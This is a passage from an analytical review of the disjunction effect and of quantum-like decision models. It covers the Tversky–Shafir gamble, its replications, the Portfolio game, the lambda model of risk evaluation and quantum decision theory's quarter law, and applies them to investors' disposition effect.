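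Tversky and Shafir explained the drop in terms of people's reasons for playing. Someone who has won $200 can play again knowing she will still be ahead if she loses, while someone who has lost $100 may want to win it back. Someone without news has neither reason and, they suggested, is reluctant to think through both possibilities. Once people were aware of what they would do after each outcome, the inconsistency went away.

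They also gave a version of this explanation in terms of prospect theory. With the value function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the options have these values:

| | Stop | Play again |
|---|---|---|
| After winning $200 | 105.9 | 126.2 |
| After losing $100 | −129.5 | −90.4 |
| No news | 0 | −11.8 |

Playing is better after a win or a loss, and stopping is better without news. The last row assumes that a person who does not know the first result ignores it and judges the new bet from zero. If she gave the two possible results equal weight, stopping would have a value of −11.8 and playing a value of 17.9, so she would play. The effect therefore depends on the assumption that people ignore a result they have not seen.

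### What group rates can show

Many researchers have treated the drop as a violation of the law of total probability, and so as a reason to use quantum models. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, argue that the law does not apply to this comparison, because people with and without news are in different situations.

They give an example in which half the population would play only after a win, the other half would play only after a loss, and nobody would play without news. The share who play is then 50 per cent in the group told of a win, 50 per cent in the group told of a loss and 0 per cent in the group told nothing, which is an extreme disjunction effect. Yet nobody breaks the sure-thing principle, because nobody would play both after a win and after a loss.

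Group rates can still reveal a violation if they are extreme enough. If 69 per cent of people play after a win and 57 per cent after a loss, at least 26 per cent must be willing to play after both. The sure-thing principle requires all of them to play without news as well, so a rate below 26 per cent would prove that some people had broken it. In the 1992 experiment, 38 per cent played without news, which is above this limit. Under the general rule, which Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call the disjunction law, the share who play without news must be at least the sum of the other two shares minus 100 per cent, and no more than their sum.

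Data on individuals test the principle more directly. Of the 98 people who faced all three conditions, 26 played after a win and after a loss but not without news, and 4 played only without news, so 30 broke the principle. But Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos argue in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* that each answer is partly a matter of chance, so one set of three answers does not reveal a person's fixed preferences.

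The 1992 data support them. If each person's three answers had been independent, the group rates would have produced about 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64 × 98 = 25.5 people with the first pattern and 0.31 × 0.41 × 0.36 × 98 = 4.5 with the second, for a total of 30, the number observed. The individual answers therefore add little to the evidence from the group rates.

### Replications

Later experiments have not reliably reproduced the drop. Kuhberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) repeated the gamble in Austria with the original stakes and with smaller ones, and found no significant effect. In one experiment they led students to believe they were risking their own money, then cancelled the debts. Lambdin and Burdsal (2007) argued that the sure-thing principle can be tested only on people who would play after both a win and a loss, and that some of the Austrian data support an effect when only those people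 are counted. Broekaert and colleagues reject this argument, again because it treats chance answers as fixed preferences.

Ziano and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 with 890 online participants. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The replication confirmed another finding from the 1992 paper, that people will pay to put off a decision until they have news. For the gamble, the effect size was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.26 in the original.

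The most informative test is the second experiment by Broekaert and colleagues, which had 1,119 online participants, 822 of whom passed attention checks. The possible win ranged from $50 to $400, and the possible loss was always half as much. About half the participants answered all the questions with a known first result before those without news, and the rest did the reverse.

The table shows the rates for bets of $200 against $100 or their equivalent, except for the real-money experiment, which used smaller stakes. The rates for Broekaert and colleagues come from adding up the patterns of individual answers.

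| Experiment | People | Played after a win | Played after a loss | Played without news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, same people | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| Tversky and Shafir, separate groups | 213 | 69% | 57% | 38% |
| Kuhberger and colleagues, separate groups | 177 | 60% | 47% | 47% |
| Kuhberger and colleagues, same people | 35 | 80% | 37% | 43% |
| Kuhberger and colleagues, real money | 97 | 68% | 32% | 38% |
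| Lambdin and Burdsal | 57 | 63% | 46% | 37% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random order | 94 | 45% | 66% | 60% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 407 | 60% | 73% | 67% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, no news first | 415 | 58% | 65% | 70% |

When the questions with known results came first, the rate of playing without news was between the rates after a win and after a loss. When the questions without news came first, people played more without news than after either result, the opposite of the disjunction effect. Among the 429 more risk-averse participants, playing without news dropped slightly in the first order, with borderline statistical significance, and rose clearly in the second.

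The 98 people in the 1992 experiment also faced the choices with known results first, so the order may have contributed to the drop. The order cannot fully explain it, because the drop was as large in separate groups, where each person answered only once.

The results also count against the explanation from prospect theory, which does not account for the order of the questions. Prospect theory implies that the advantage of playing after a win or a loss grows with the stakes, but participants played less as the stakes rose. Broekaert and colleagues fitted a quantum model in which beliefs change over time and reported that it described the reversal between the two orders, while a similar classical model did not.

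### The Portfolio game

Haven and Khrennikova turned the gamble into an investment task for students at the University of Leicester's business school. Each participant imagined borrowing £1,000 to invest in a portfolio. The portfolio had an even chance of gaining 20 per cent or losing 10 per cent between nine and ten o'clock, and again between ten and eleven. Each hour would bring a gain of £200 or a loss of £100, for an average profit of £50.

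The experiment used imaginary money, and everyone took part in the first hour. At ten o'clock a portfolio manager, who had no influence on the price, reported a gain or a loss, or released no information. Participants then chose whether to keep the returns for the second hour or quit.

The first of three studies, a pilot, split 118 postgraduates into separate groups, one for each condition. In the main study, 60 students faced all three conditions, two to three weeks apart. In the "belief elucidation" study, 29 students saw the three conditions together on one page and said what they would do if they believed they had gained, then if they believed they had lost, and finally if they did not know.

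| Study | Played after a win | Played after a loss | Played without news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (118) | 40.5% | 67.5% | 52.8% |
| Main (60) | 65.0% | 66.7% | 48.3% |
| Belief elucidation (29) | 48.3% | 55.2% | 55.2% |

In the pilot, the rate of play differed greatly between winners and losers, but there was no disjunction effect, since the rate without news was close to the average of the other two. The main study showed a disjunction effect but almost no difference between winners and losers. The only pattern that appeared in both studies was a tendency to play at least as often after a loss as after a win.

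The reported statistics overstate the evidence. For the difference between winners and losers in the pilot, the paper gives a chi-square of 13.98, a measure of how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. From the reported percentages, 17 of 42 people played after a win and 27 of 40 after a loss. A standard comparison of these groups gives a chi-square of 6.02, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 14 times in 1,000. The paper's figure results from testing the winners against a fixed rate of 67.5 per cent, as if that rate were known exactly, although it was estimated from only 40 people.

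Even the corrected figure is optimistic, because Haven and Khrennikova assigned whole seminar groups to conditions and students in the same seminar may resemble one another. If so, the pilot provides less independent evidence than 118 separate people would.

The same shortcut affects the main study. Haven and Khrennikova compared the 48.3 per cent who played without news with a benchmark of 65.85 per cent, the average of the rates after a win and a loss, and obtained a chi-square of 8.19. But the benchmark is itself an estimate from the same 60 people, so their paired tests are more appropriate. These show a significant difference between no news and a loss (p just under 0.035), but none between no news and a win. After correction for three comparisons, the significant difference would not pass the usual 5 per cent threshold.

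In the belief elucidation study, the conditions did not differ significantly. Haven and Khrennikova conclude that people choose consistently when they have to think about each outcome, as Tversky and Shafir had found. But with only 29 people, each rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Also, if thinking about the outcomes had removed the reluctance to play without news, the rate of playing without news should have risen to about 65 per cent. It rose by only 7 points compared with the main study, while the rates after a win and a loss fell by 17 and 11 points.

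The paper discusses the drop partly as ambiguity aversion, but the instructions gave the probabilities as "strictly 50%", so the participants faced risk, not ambiguity. A participant who plays again without news has a 25 per cent chance of finishing £400 ahead, a 50 per cent chance of finishing £100 ahead and a 25 per cent chance of finishing £200 behind. Haven and Khrennikova themselves note that known odds leave no reason for ambiguity aversion. They rely instead on Tversky and Shafir's explanation that people do not work through the consequences of a result they have not seen.

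One of their side results fits that explanation. When they asked students about a single investment with even odds and an average profit of £50 or more, 46 per cent said they would accept it. This is close to the 48.3 per cent who played without news in the main study, as expected if people without news judged the second hour on its own.

### Solving for the angle

In the quantum model, a participant who gets no news is in a superposition of having won and having lost when she decides whether to play. News moves her into one of these two definite states before she decides. Without news, the two routes to "play" can interfere, which changes the probability that she plays.

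Haven and Khrennikova fit this model to the pilot and main study combined. The pooled rates of playing are 0.549 after a win, 0.67 after a loss and 0.50 without news. The classical average is

0.5 × 0.549 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.6095,

so the interference term must be 0.50 − 0.6095 = −0.1095. In the quantum formula this term equals 2cosθ × √(0.5 × 0.549 × 0.5 × 0.67), or 0.6065 × cosθ. Dividing gives

cosθ = −0.1095 ÷ 0.6065 = −0.18,

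an angle of about 100°. The same calculation for quitting starts from a classical average of 0.3905 and an observed rate of 0.50. It gives cosθ = 0.1095 ÷ 0.3858 = 0.28, or about 74°.

They then use the angles to write the participant's belief state. Its coordinate for playing is the complex number 0.419 + 0.569i, whose squared length is 0.419² + 0.569² = 0.50. This matches the data only because they chose the angle to fit the observed 0.50. The second angle gives no independent support for the model either, since the probabilities of playing and quitting add up to one with or without interference.

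A useful model would let researchers estimate the angle from one set of data and apply it to another. The angle varies considerably across the Portfolio studies and the earlier gambles that Haven and Khrennikova pooled for comparison:

| Data | Classical average | Observed without news | cosθ for playing | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.540 | 0.528 | −0.02 | 91° |
| Main | 0.658 | 0.483 | −0.27 | 105° |
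| Belief elucidation | 0.517 | 0.552 | 0.07 | 86° |
| Pilot and main pooled | 0.610 | 0.500 | −0.18 | 100° |
| Earlier gambles pooled | 0.597 | 0.393 | −0.34 | 110° |

If Haven and Khrennikova had taken the angle from the earlier gambles, they would have predicted that 40 per cent of their participants would play without news (0.6095 − 0.345 × 0.6065 = 0.40). Of 96 participants, 50 per cent did, about two standard errors more than predicted. The classical average of 61 per cent was too high by a similar amount, so this small test favours neither prediction.

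The fit also excludes very little. Since a cosine can take any value from −1 to 1, the quantum formula can combine the pooled rates after a win and a loss to fit any rate without news between 22.4 and 99.5 per cent. The disjunction law, which holds whenever everyone obeys the sure-thing principle, allows any rate from 21.9 to 100 per cent. When the first bet has even odds, the range that the formula can fit always lies within the range that the disjunction law allows. So if the simple quantum formula can explain the group data from such an experiment, those data cannot prove that anyone broke the sure-thing principle.

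Critics have made similar complaints about other quantum models of the disjunction effect. Moreira and Wichert (2016) found that the models require values for many quantum parameters and can handle only very small decision problems. *A quantum model of strategic decision-making explains the disjunction effect* describes a stricter test, without fitted parameters, that uses the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, many people compete when they know their opponent's move, whatever it is, but cooperate when they do not know it. Existing results did not allow such a test, so the study used a new experimental design, and it reported that the quantum model was viable. The Portfolio game has had no comparable test.

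The Portfolio game also does not fit the simplest quantum model, in which the states for "won" and "lost" are perpendicular. That model requires the table of conditional probabilities to be doubly stochastic, so the rates of playing after a win and after a loss should add up to 1, as should the rates of quitting. The rates of playing add up to 1.219 and the rates of quitting to 0.781. Haven and Khrennikova therefore use generalised operators, which allow for states that are not perpendicular.

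Oddly, although winning and losing exclude each other, the angles in the paper give their two states an overlap of 0.97, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Because an angle and its negative have the same cosine, the model would fit the data equally well if one of the two angles had the opposite sign, but the overlap would then be 0.23. The data therefore do not determine whether the states for winning and losing are almost identical or nearly perpendicular.

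### Playing on and keeping a losing share

Quitting the Portfolio game after a loss resembles selling a losing share, and playing on resembles keeping it, because a participant who quits gives up further returns and accepts being £100 down. In the pilot, 59.5 per cent quit after a gain and 32.5 per cent after a loss, so participants were 1.8 times as likely to close a winning position as a losing one. This is slightly above the ratio of 1.5 that Odean found among real investors. In the main study, 35 per cent quit after a gain and 33.3 per cent after a loss, a ratio of only 1.05.

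The Portfolio game makes it easier than trading records do to see whether a previous loss changes people's appetite for risk. Participants know that the odds for the second hour are the same after a gain and a loss, so a belief that prices will bounce back should not affect their choice. But among the financial professionals in *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect*, the main cause of the effect seemed to be updating beliefs too little, which the Portfolio game rules out by telling participants the odds.

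The game otherwise differs from owning shares. Participants did not choose the investment or risk their own money, and they held nothing else, so they could not sell a winner while keeping a loser. Playing on also had an expected profit of 5 per cent of the original stake in an hour, so someone who continued after a loss was not necessarily trying to avoid admitting the loss. Haven and Khrennikova link playing on after a loss to the wish to break even, and identify it with both loss aversion and the disposition effect. But the disposition effect also requires people to be more willing to quit after a gain, and in the main study they were not.

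The direction of the difference varies between versions of the gamble. In the experiments by Tversky and Shafir, Kuhberger and colleagues, and Lambdin and Burdsal, people played more often after a win than after a loss, the opposite of the disposition effect. In Tversky and Shafir's 1992 experiment, 28 per cent of people played after a win but not after a loss, while 18 per cent did the reverse.

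In the larger experiment by Broekaert and colleagues, with the same stakes, the reverse pattern of playing only after a loss was more common. When the known results came first, 28 per cent of participants played only after the loss and 15 per cent only after the win. When the no-news case came first, the shares were 26 and 19 per cent. However, these participants were deciding whether to accept a new coin toss, not whether to keep an asset they already owned.

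The quantum part of Haven and Khrennikova's model applies only to the condition without news. The closest market equivalent is an investor who decides about a share without looking at its price, but investors who sell winners or keep losers usually know whether they have gained or lost. For people who know their result, the model takes the observed rates of 0.549 and 0.67 as inputs, so it does not explain why they would be more willing to quit after a gain than after a loss.

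## The disposition effect as a change in how an owner evaluates risk

A quantum account of the disposition effect therefore has to apply to investors who know whether they are ahead or behind. The most direct attempt starts from people's related habit of asking more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it.

### Asking prices and offers

Economists call this the endowment effect. In an experiment published by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in 1990, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted about twice as much to sell it as other students would pay for one. The smallest sum an owner would take is her willingness to accept, and the largest sum a buyer would give is her willingness to pay. Similar gaps between the two appear for lottery tickets.

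Income limits what a buyer can offer but not what an owner can ask, so it could explain part of the gap. Experimenters also find the gap, however, for objects too cheap for income to matter. In prospect theory, giving up the mug counts as a loss, and losses weigh more than gains. *Empirical evaluation of third-generation prospect theory* (Birnbaum, 2017) examines a version of the theory that extends this idea to gambles by combining the price with each possible outcome.

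A ticket has an even chance of paying £100 or nothing. A buyer who pays £30 counts winning as a gain of £70 and losing as a loss of £30. An owner who sells for £70 counts the sale as a gain of £70 if the ticket would have lost, and as a loss of £30 if it would have won. Without probability weighting, the same 1992 value function implies that the buyer would pay at most £28 and the owner would ask at least £72.

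### A ticket against cash

*A Quantum-like Model of Selection Behavior* (Asano, Basieva and colleagues, 2017) instead explains the gap by a change in attitude to risk. A person compares a sum of cash x with a ticket that pays y with probability p and nothing with probability q = 1 − p. The model gives separate axes to winning with the ticket, losing with it and having the cash. The ticket's state is a superposition with coordinates √p for winning and √q for losing. Adding the cash state and scaling the sum to length 1 gives the comparison state, with coordinates √(p/2) for winning, √(q/2) for losing and √(1/2) for the cash.

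The model represents the person's comparison of outcomes with an operator, a table of the differences in utility between each pair. Suppose the ticket has an even chance of paying £100, the cash is £40, and the person's utility equals the amount in pounds.

| | Win | Lose | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0 | −100λ | 60 |
| Lose | −100λ | 0 | −40 |
| Cash | 60 | −40 | 0 |

Winning is £60 better than the cash, which counts for the ticket, and losing is £40 worse, which counts against it. The other entry is the £100 difference between the ticket's two outcomes, multiplied by −λ. Asano and colleagues call λ the "degree of evaluation of risk". A positive λ means that the gap between winning and losing puts the person off, perhaps because she dreads missing the £100. A negative λ means that the gap attracts her.

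Like the interference term in earlier models, λ comes from the cosine of an angle, so it lies between −1 and 1. Every pair of outcomes has such an angle. Asano and colleagues set the angles for the comparisons with cash so that the differences in those comparisons count in full, and leave only λ free.

To score the ticket, multiply each entry by the coordinates of its two outcomes and add up the table. Each pair appears twice, so the total is

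2 × 0.5 × 0.707 × 60 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.707 × 40 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100λ = 14.1 − 50λ.

A positive score means that she prefers the ticket. She therefore takes the ticket if λ is 0 and the cash if λ is 0.3. For any ticket and any sum of cash, the score is

√p × (u(y) − u(x)) − √q × u(x) − λ√(pq) × u(y),

where u is an ordinary utility function with u(0) = 0. Setting the score to zero gives the sum of cash that she finds exactly as good as the ticket, its cash equivalent:

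u(x) = √p × (1 − λ√q) × u(y) ÷ (√p + √q).

The square roots appear because the person has not yet drawn the ticket and holds both outcomes in superposition. Asano and colleagues also describe a mixed state for someone who has seen the draw. There, plain probabilities replace the square roots, the comparison between winning and losing disappears, and the ticket is worth p × u(y), as in expected utility.

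### What λ does to the price

The next table gives the cash equivalent as a share of the prize's utility.

| Chance of winning | λ = −0.3 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

When λ is zero, a 10 per cent chance counts as 25 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 75 per cent. The square roots produce this pattern, which prospect theory's weighting function also describes. But the follow-up paper to this model concedes that nobody has given a psychological reason why people should use square roots rather than some other power.

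Square-root weights can also give a worse gamble a higher value. With λ at zero, the model values an even chance of £100 at £50. If half of the winning tickets paid £99 instead, the gamble would be slightly worse, with a 25 per cent chance of £100, a 25 per cent chance of £99 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. But the model would value it at about £58.30, because two small chances have more weight than one chance of the same total size. A share has many possible future prices, so its value in the model depends on how finely someone lists them.

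Asano and colleagues explain the endowment effect by assuming that a seller has a lower λ than a buyer. The seller is giving up the draw, so she may not fear its outcome, while the buyer expects to face it. For the even chance of £100, a seller with a λ of −0.3 asks £61 and a buyer with a λ of 0.3 offers £39. There is a gap whenever the seller's λ is below the buyer's, even if it is not negative. The assumption that sellers have a lower λ is plausible, but the formula does not imply it.

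The same assumption can explain preference reversals, in which people choose one ticket over another but set a higher selling price on the one they rejected. Suppose ticket A has an 80 per cent chance of paying £12 and ticket B has a 20 per cent chance of paying £27. A person with a λ of 0.4 prefers A in a direct choice. If her λ drops to zero when she sells, she asks £8 for A and £9 for B.

However, the formula cannot explain the price gap for mugs. An owner is certain to have the mug if she keeps it, so q is zero, the term with λ vanishes, and buyer and seller should name the same price. Something else must cause the gap for mugs, and it could well cause part of the gap for tickets too.

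λ also measures different things in different examples. When Asano and colleagues apply the model to Ellsberg's three-colour urn, they set λ to zero for the bet with known odds and above zero for the bet with unknown odds. If the person thinks the two uncertain colours are equally common, any positive λ then gives Ellsberg's choices. Here λ measures dislike of ambiguity, but when the model prices tickets with known odds, λ measures dislike of risk. Shares involve both ambiguity and risk, which a single λ cannot separate.

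Classical models can also describe the gap between buying and selling prices. Birnbaum, Yeary and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical evaluation of four models of buying and selling prices of gambles*, compared several, including configural weighting, in which a buyer gives more weight to the worse outcome than a seller does. For a ticket with one prize, λ has the same effect, because it changes only the share of the prize's utility that counts. Asking prices and offers for a single such ticket therefore cannot show which account is right.

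### Two lotteries on shared axes

A later version of the model lets a person's thoughts about one option affect her view of the other. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum-like model of subjective expected utility*, represent two lotteries, A and B, as two bases in the same space, much as the signal and price questions shared one sheet of paper. The axes for A's outcomes can lie at an angle to those for B's. Once she imagines an outcome of A, her state is then a combination of several outcomes of B, and the Born rule gives the probability of each.

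Her belief state is again the sum of the states for A and B. When she imagines switching from an outcome of B to an outcome of A, she gains the utility of the A outcome and loses the utility of the B outcome. For a switch from A to B, the gain and loss are reversed. The comparison operator is the difference between these two sets of switches, and she chooses A if the operator's average in her belief state is zero or more.

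This average splits into four parts, each with its own angles. In the simplest part, she compares the expected utilities of A and B using the square-root weights, then multiplies the difference by a cosine. If the cosine is negative, the comparison favours the lottery with the lower expected utility. The model has so many angles to choose that it can represent a wide range of behaviour and rules out little. Basieva and colleagues describe it as a descriptive theory, like prospect theory, and say they have no explanation of how the brain would carry out the weighting.

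They suggest that a person builds her comparison operator from past decisions, has separate operators for, say, financial and private matters, and may change them after a bad experience. An investor could therefore evaluate risk differently after a loss. But they leave this learning out of the paper, so the model does not specify the direction or size of the change.

### From owners to losing shares

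Polina Khrennikova, a co-author of that paper and of the Portfolio game study, took the step from the endowment effect to the disposition effect in 2019. Her argument needs these premises:

1. A share is a kind of lottery, because its future price is uncertain.
2. A shareholder who considers selling is in the position of a ticket's owner, so her λ is lower than a buyer's.
3. A lower λ makes her asking price higher than buyers' offers.
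4. An investor who holds a losing share refuses to sell for this reason.

Treating a share as a lottery with unknown odds is reasonable, but it is less clear that shareholders feel the endowment effect strongly. The gap between asking prices and offers tends to narrow when people repeat the experiment, and it is smaller for ordinary market goods than for things people rarely trade. Shares have a public price, and many investors trade them often.

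The formula supports the third premise, since a smaller λ gives a larger certainty equivalent. But Khrennikova writes that the seller has the lower certainty equivalent, which seems to conflict with the formula. The explanation works only if the owner values the share more than buyers do, as in Asano and colleagues' account, because an owner who valued it less would gladly sell at the market price.

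The last premise is the weakest, because the formula does not contain the purchase price. Consider again the investor who paid €100 for each of two shares, one now at €120 and the other at €80. Suppose that each is equally likely to rise or fall by 10 per cent. For an asset with two equally likely values, h and l, the same scoring method gives a cash equivalent of

(h + l) ÷ 2 − 0.354 × λ × (h − l).

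With a λ of −0.3, she values the winner at €122.55 and the loser at €81.70. Each value is 2.1 per cent above the share's market price, so she keeps both shares. The endowment effect can explain why investors are slow to sell shares in general, but not why they sell winners more readily than losers.

To produce the disposition effect here, λ must be positive after a gain and negative after a loss. With a λ of 0.3, the investor values the winner at only €117.45 and sells it. This change of sign is a further assumption, and it fits badly with the endowment effect. If she was willing to buy at the market price with no expected profit, her λ as a buyer was zero or less. Owning the share should have lowered it, but she needs a λ above zero to sell the winner. The usual argument from prospect theory has a similar problem with the purchase.

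The problem remains even if the shares make a profit on average. If each share is equally likely to rise by 12 per cent or fall by 10 per cent, she buys when her λ is below 0.13 and sells when it is above 0.13. For her to sell after a gain, the gain must therefore raise λ by more than the purchase lowered it.

Khrennikova cites the Portfolio game in support. But of the studies by Haven and Khrennikova, only the pilot clearly points to a higher λ after a gain, and the participants owned nothing they could feel attached to.

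### λ and the reference point

Asano and colleagues compare λ with the reference point of prospect theory because both change with a person's situation. They add that λ can represent how that person evaluates gains and losses. This is true in the sense that anyone can translate the predictions of prospect theory into values of λ.

The share bought at £50 is equally likely to rise or fall by £10 in the next period. Prospect theory, again without probability weighting, gives the amount of cash that an investor would find as good as holding the share. The last column shows the value of λ for which the quantum-like model gives the same amount.

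| Current price | Cash equivalent in prospect theory | Matching λ |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | £47.67 | 0.33 |
| £60 | £59.10 | 0.13 |
| £40 | £40.90 | −0.13 |
| £100 | £99.88 | 0.02 |

One value function and one reference point determine all four values of λ, which are positive after a gain and negative after a loss, as the disposition effect requires. The quantum-like model has no rule that links λ to the purchase price, so a researcher has to supply each value separately.

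λ is more flexible because no rule sets its value. In prospect theory, the investor's reason to sell fades as the gain grows, so the λ that matches it is close to zero at £100. Kaustia found that Finnish households' tendency to sell jumped at the purchase price but did not fade in this way. A λ that switched at the purchase price and stayed constant on each side would match this pattern better than prospect theory does, but the match would come from placing the switch where Kaustia found the jump.

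Similarly, λ could rise for a winning share when the investor's other shares are at a loss. This would describe what Engelberg and colleagues found in household portfolios, but the model would not have predicted it.

### How to measure λ

No later study seems to have estimated λ for owners after gains and after losses. Trading records cannot separate λ from an investor's beliefs. In the example of the €80 share, an owner with a λ of −0.3 who thinks a rise and a fall are equally likely values it at €81.70. An owner with a λ of zero who puts the chance of a rise at 70 per cent gives it the same value. Both keep the share, so their trading records look the same.

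An experiment could remove this problem by stating the odds. Participants would gain or lose money on an asset that they had chosen, and then give the lowest price at which they would sell it, knowing its chances in the next round. Turning the formula round gives their λ:

λ = (1 − (x ÷ y) × (√p + √q) ÷ √p) ÷ √q,

if they value money at face value. An owner who asks £55 for an even chance of £100 has a λ of −0.14, and one who asks £45 has a λ of 0.14. The account requires the higher value after a gain and the lower one after a loss, ideally in the same person. People without the asset should also state what they would pay for it, to show whether owning it lowers λ in the first place.

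Asking for prices at several probabilities would test the formula. The owner's £55 asking price determines λ. If λ stays the same, the formula predicts that she will ask £28 for a 10 per cent chance of £100 and £78 for a 90 per cent chance. The experimenters would also need to measure the curvature of her utility with separate questions.

The closest existing data on this account are the risk attitudes of financial professionals reported in *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect*. Among those who showed the disposition effect, risk attitudes changed less often in the direction the account requires than in the opposite direction, which is weak evidence against it.

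The model can produce the disposition effect in this experiment without any change in λ. After a rise, the asset had a 62.5 per cent chance of ending at €32 and otherwise ended at €16. With a λ of zero, the square-root weights turn 62.5 per cent into 56.4 per cent, so the participant values the asset at €25.02 and sells it for the €26 on offer. After a fall, the weights turn a 37.5 per cent chance of €16 into 43.6 per cent, so the participant values the asset at €6.98 and refuses €6. Any constant λ between −0.18 and 0.18 gives the same two choices.

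The weights pull every probability towards one half, which has the same effect on these choices as updating beliefs too little. A classical weighting function of a similar shape would work equally well, so the result does not specifically support the quantum formalism. The weights also cannot explain the beliefs measured with matching probabilities. They would distort the asset's chance of rising and the known chance equally, so a participant with correct beliefs should still have given a matching probability of 62.5 per cent for a rise after a rise. The participants' answers implied less updating than that.

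λ may not be a stable feature of a person. Asano and colleagues suggest that it might reflect personality, habits and experience. If so, someone with a generally low λ should set high asking prices and also make high offers. But in three surveys of 3,000 US adults in total, with real payments, most participants asked more for a lottery ticket than they would pay for one, and the two prices were almost uncorrelated across people. An owner's λ may therefore be a poor guide to the λ she had as a buyer, so an experiment would have to measure both.

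## Quantum decision theory: utility plus an attraction term

The λ model depends on a number that nobody has measured for shareholders. Quantum decision theory, which the physicists Vyacheslav Yukalov and Didier Sornette introduced in 2008, fixes the corresponding number in advance by a rule. Yukalov has also applied the theory to the disposition effect.

### Two parts of a choice probability

The theory gives the probability p that a person chooses an option, or the share of a group that chooses it, as a sum:

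p = f + q.

The utility factor f is the probability that she would choose the option on rational grounds alone. The attraction factor q covers everything else, such as emotions, habits and the way the question is put.

For gains, f is the option's share of the total expected value. In a choice between a 40 per cent chance of 50 Swiss francs and a sure 10 francs, the expected values are 20 and 10 francs, so f is 0.67 for the gamble and 0.33 for the sure sum. If half the people choose the gamble, q is −0.17 for the gamble and +0.17 for the sure sum. The q's always sum to zero across the options because the p's and the f's each sum to one. For losses, the theory uses the inverse of each expected loss, so the option with the smaller expected loss has the larger f.

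The quantum derivation assumes that the person choosing has a hidden doubt. *Quantum Decision Theory in Simple Risky Choices* (Favre, Wittwer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of whether she trusts the experimenter to run the lottery as described. She chooses an option without settling this doubt, so two routes lead to each option, one through trust and one through distrust. The squared magnitudes of the two routes' amplitudes add up to f, and the interference between the routes is q.

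For example, let each of the four routes have length 0.5, and the angle between an option's two routes be 60° for the first option and 120° for the second. The first option has probability 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × cos 60° = 0.75, and the second has 0.25. For both options f is 0.5, so q is +0.25 for the first and −0.25 for the second. Other angles could give any q from −0.5 to 0.5.

In practice, nobody calculates the lengths or the angles. Expected values determine f, and a separate argument determines q.

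### The quarter law

According to the quarter law, q has a typical size of 0.25 when nothing else is known about the choice. Yukalov (2023) argues for this value in *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* as follows. If an option is attractive, its q is positive and cannot exceed 1 − f, because p cannot exceed 1. Since f can be anything from 0 to 1, its average is 0.5, so the average upper limit for q is also 0.5, and the midpoint between 0 and 0.5 is 0.25. The same reasoning gives −0.25 for an unattractive option.

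Other ways of representing ignorance give different values. If p and f are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average distance between them is one third. Favre and colleagues assume that q is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and obtain 0.25 by integrating q × ½ from 0 to 1. But this integral counts every negative q as zero, and the average absolute value of q under their assumption is 0.5.

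The argument works best when two options have the same expected value. If most people prefer one of them, its share must be between 50 and 100 per cent, and 75 is a reasonable guess that does not require quantum theory.

The quarter law also does not determine which option is attractive. For lotteries, Yukalov multiplies each payoff by 30 raised to the power of its probability and adds up the results. The option with the higher total has the positive q. The number 30 comes from assuming that a 75 per cent chance of a prize is as attractive as a 7.5 per cent chance of a prize ten times as large.

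### The disposition example

Yukalov's example of the disposition effect is a choice between a sure gain of x/2 and an even chance of x or nothing. With x = £100, both options have an expected value of £50, so f is 0.5 for each. The sure gain scores 50 × 30 = 1,500 and the gamble scores 100 × 30^0.5 = 548. The sure gain is more attractive, so the probability of choosing it is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

If the gains become losses, the sure loss scores −1,500 and the gamble −548. The gamble now has the higher score, so 75 per cent should choose it. Yukalov uses this reversal to explain why investors sell winners and keep losers.

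Yukalov (2022), in *Quantification of emotions in decision making*, compares the 75 per cent with an observed 77 per cent, which is the average over 18 pairs of lotteries that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, not the result for this choice alone. In every pair, f was close to 0.5. In all 18 pairs, the rule picked the option that most people had chosen, which is a good record, although he devised the rule long after the results were published. The observed shares choosing that option ranged from 58 to 92 per cent, while the predictions were all between 73 and 77 per cent, and the average error was 9 percentage points.

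Kahneman and Tversky called the reversal between gains and losses the reflection effect. In their version of this choice, 84 per cent chose a sure gain of 500 over an even chance of 1,000, and 69 per cent chose an even chance of losing 1,000 over a sure loss of 500. They asked people to imagine receiving 1,000 beforehand in the first case and 2,000 in the second. The possible final sums were therefore the same in both cases, so people's choices depended on what they counted as a gain or a loss.

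The example therefore concerns a single choice between lotteries, with no purchase price, no period of holding and no sale. To apply it to shares, take again the investor who paid €100 for each of two shares, one now at €120 and the other at €80. Suppose that each is equally likely to rise or fall by €20. The theory's prediction depends on where she starts counting:

| Outcomes counted from | Chance of selling the share at €120 | Chance of selling the share at €80 |
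|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 75% | 25% |
| Zero (the share's full value) | 75% | 75% |
| Current price | 50% | 50% |

Only the first row shows the disposition effect. As in prospect theory, the effect depends on using the purchase price as the reference point, which quantum decision theory does not require.

With that assumption, however, the theory fits the evidence on selling better than prospect theory does in one respect. For a share equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, the theory predicts a 75 per cent chance of selling after any gain, however large, and a 25 per cent chance after any loss. This is close to the pattern Kaustia found in Finnish households' sales.

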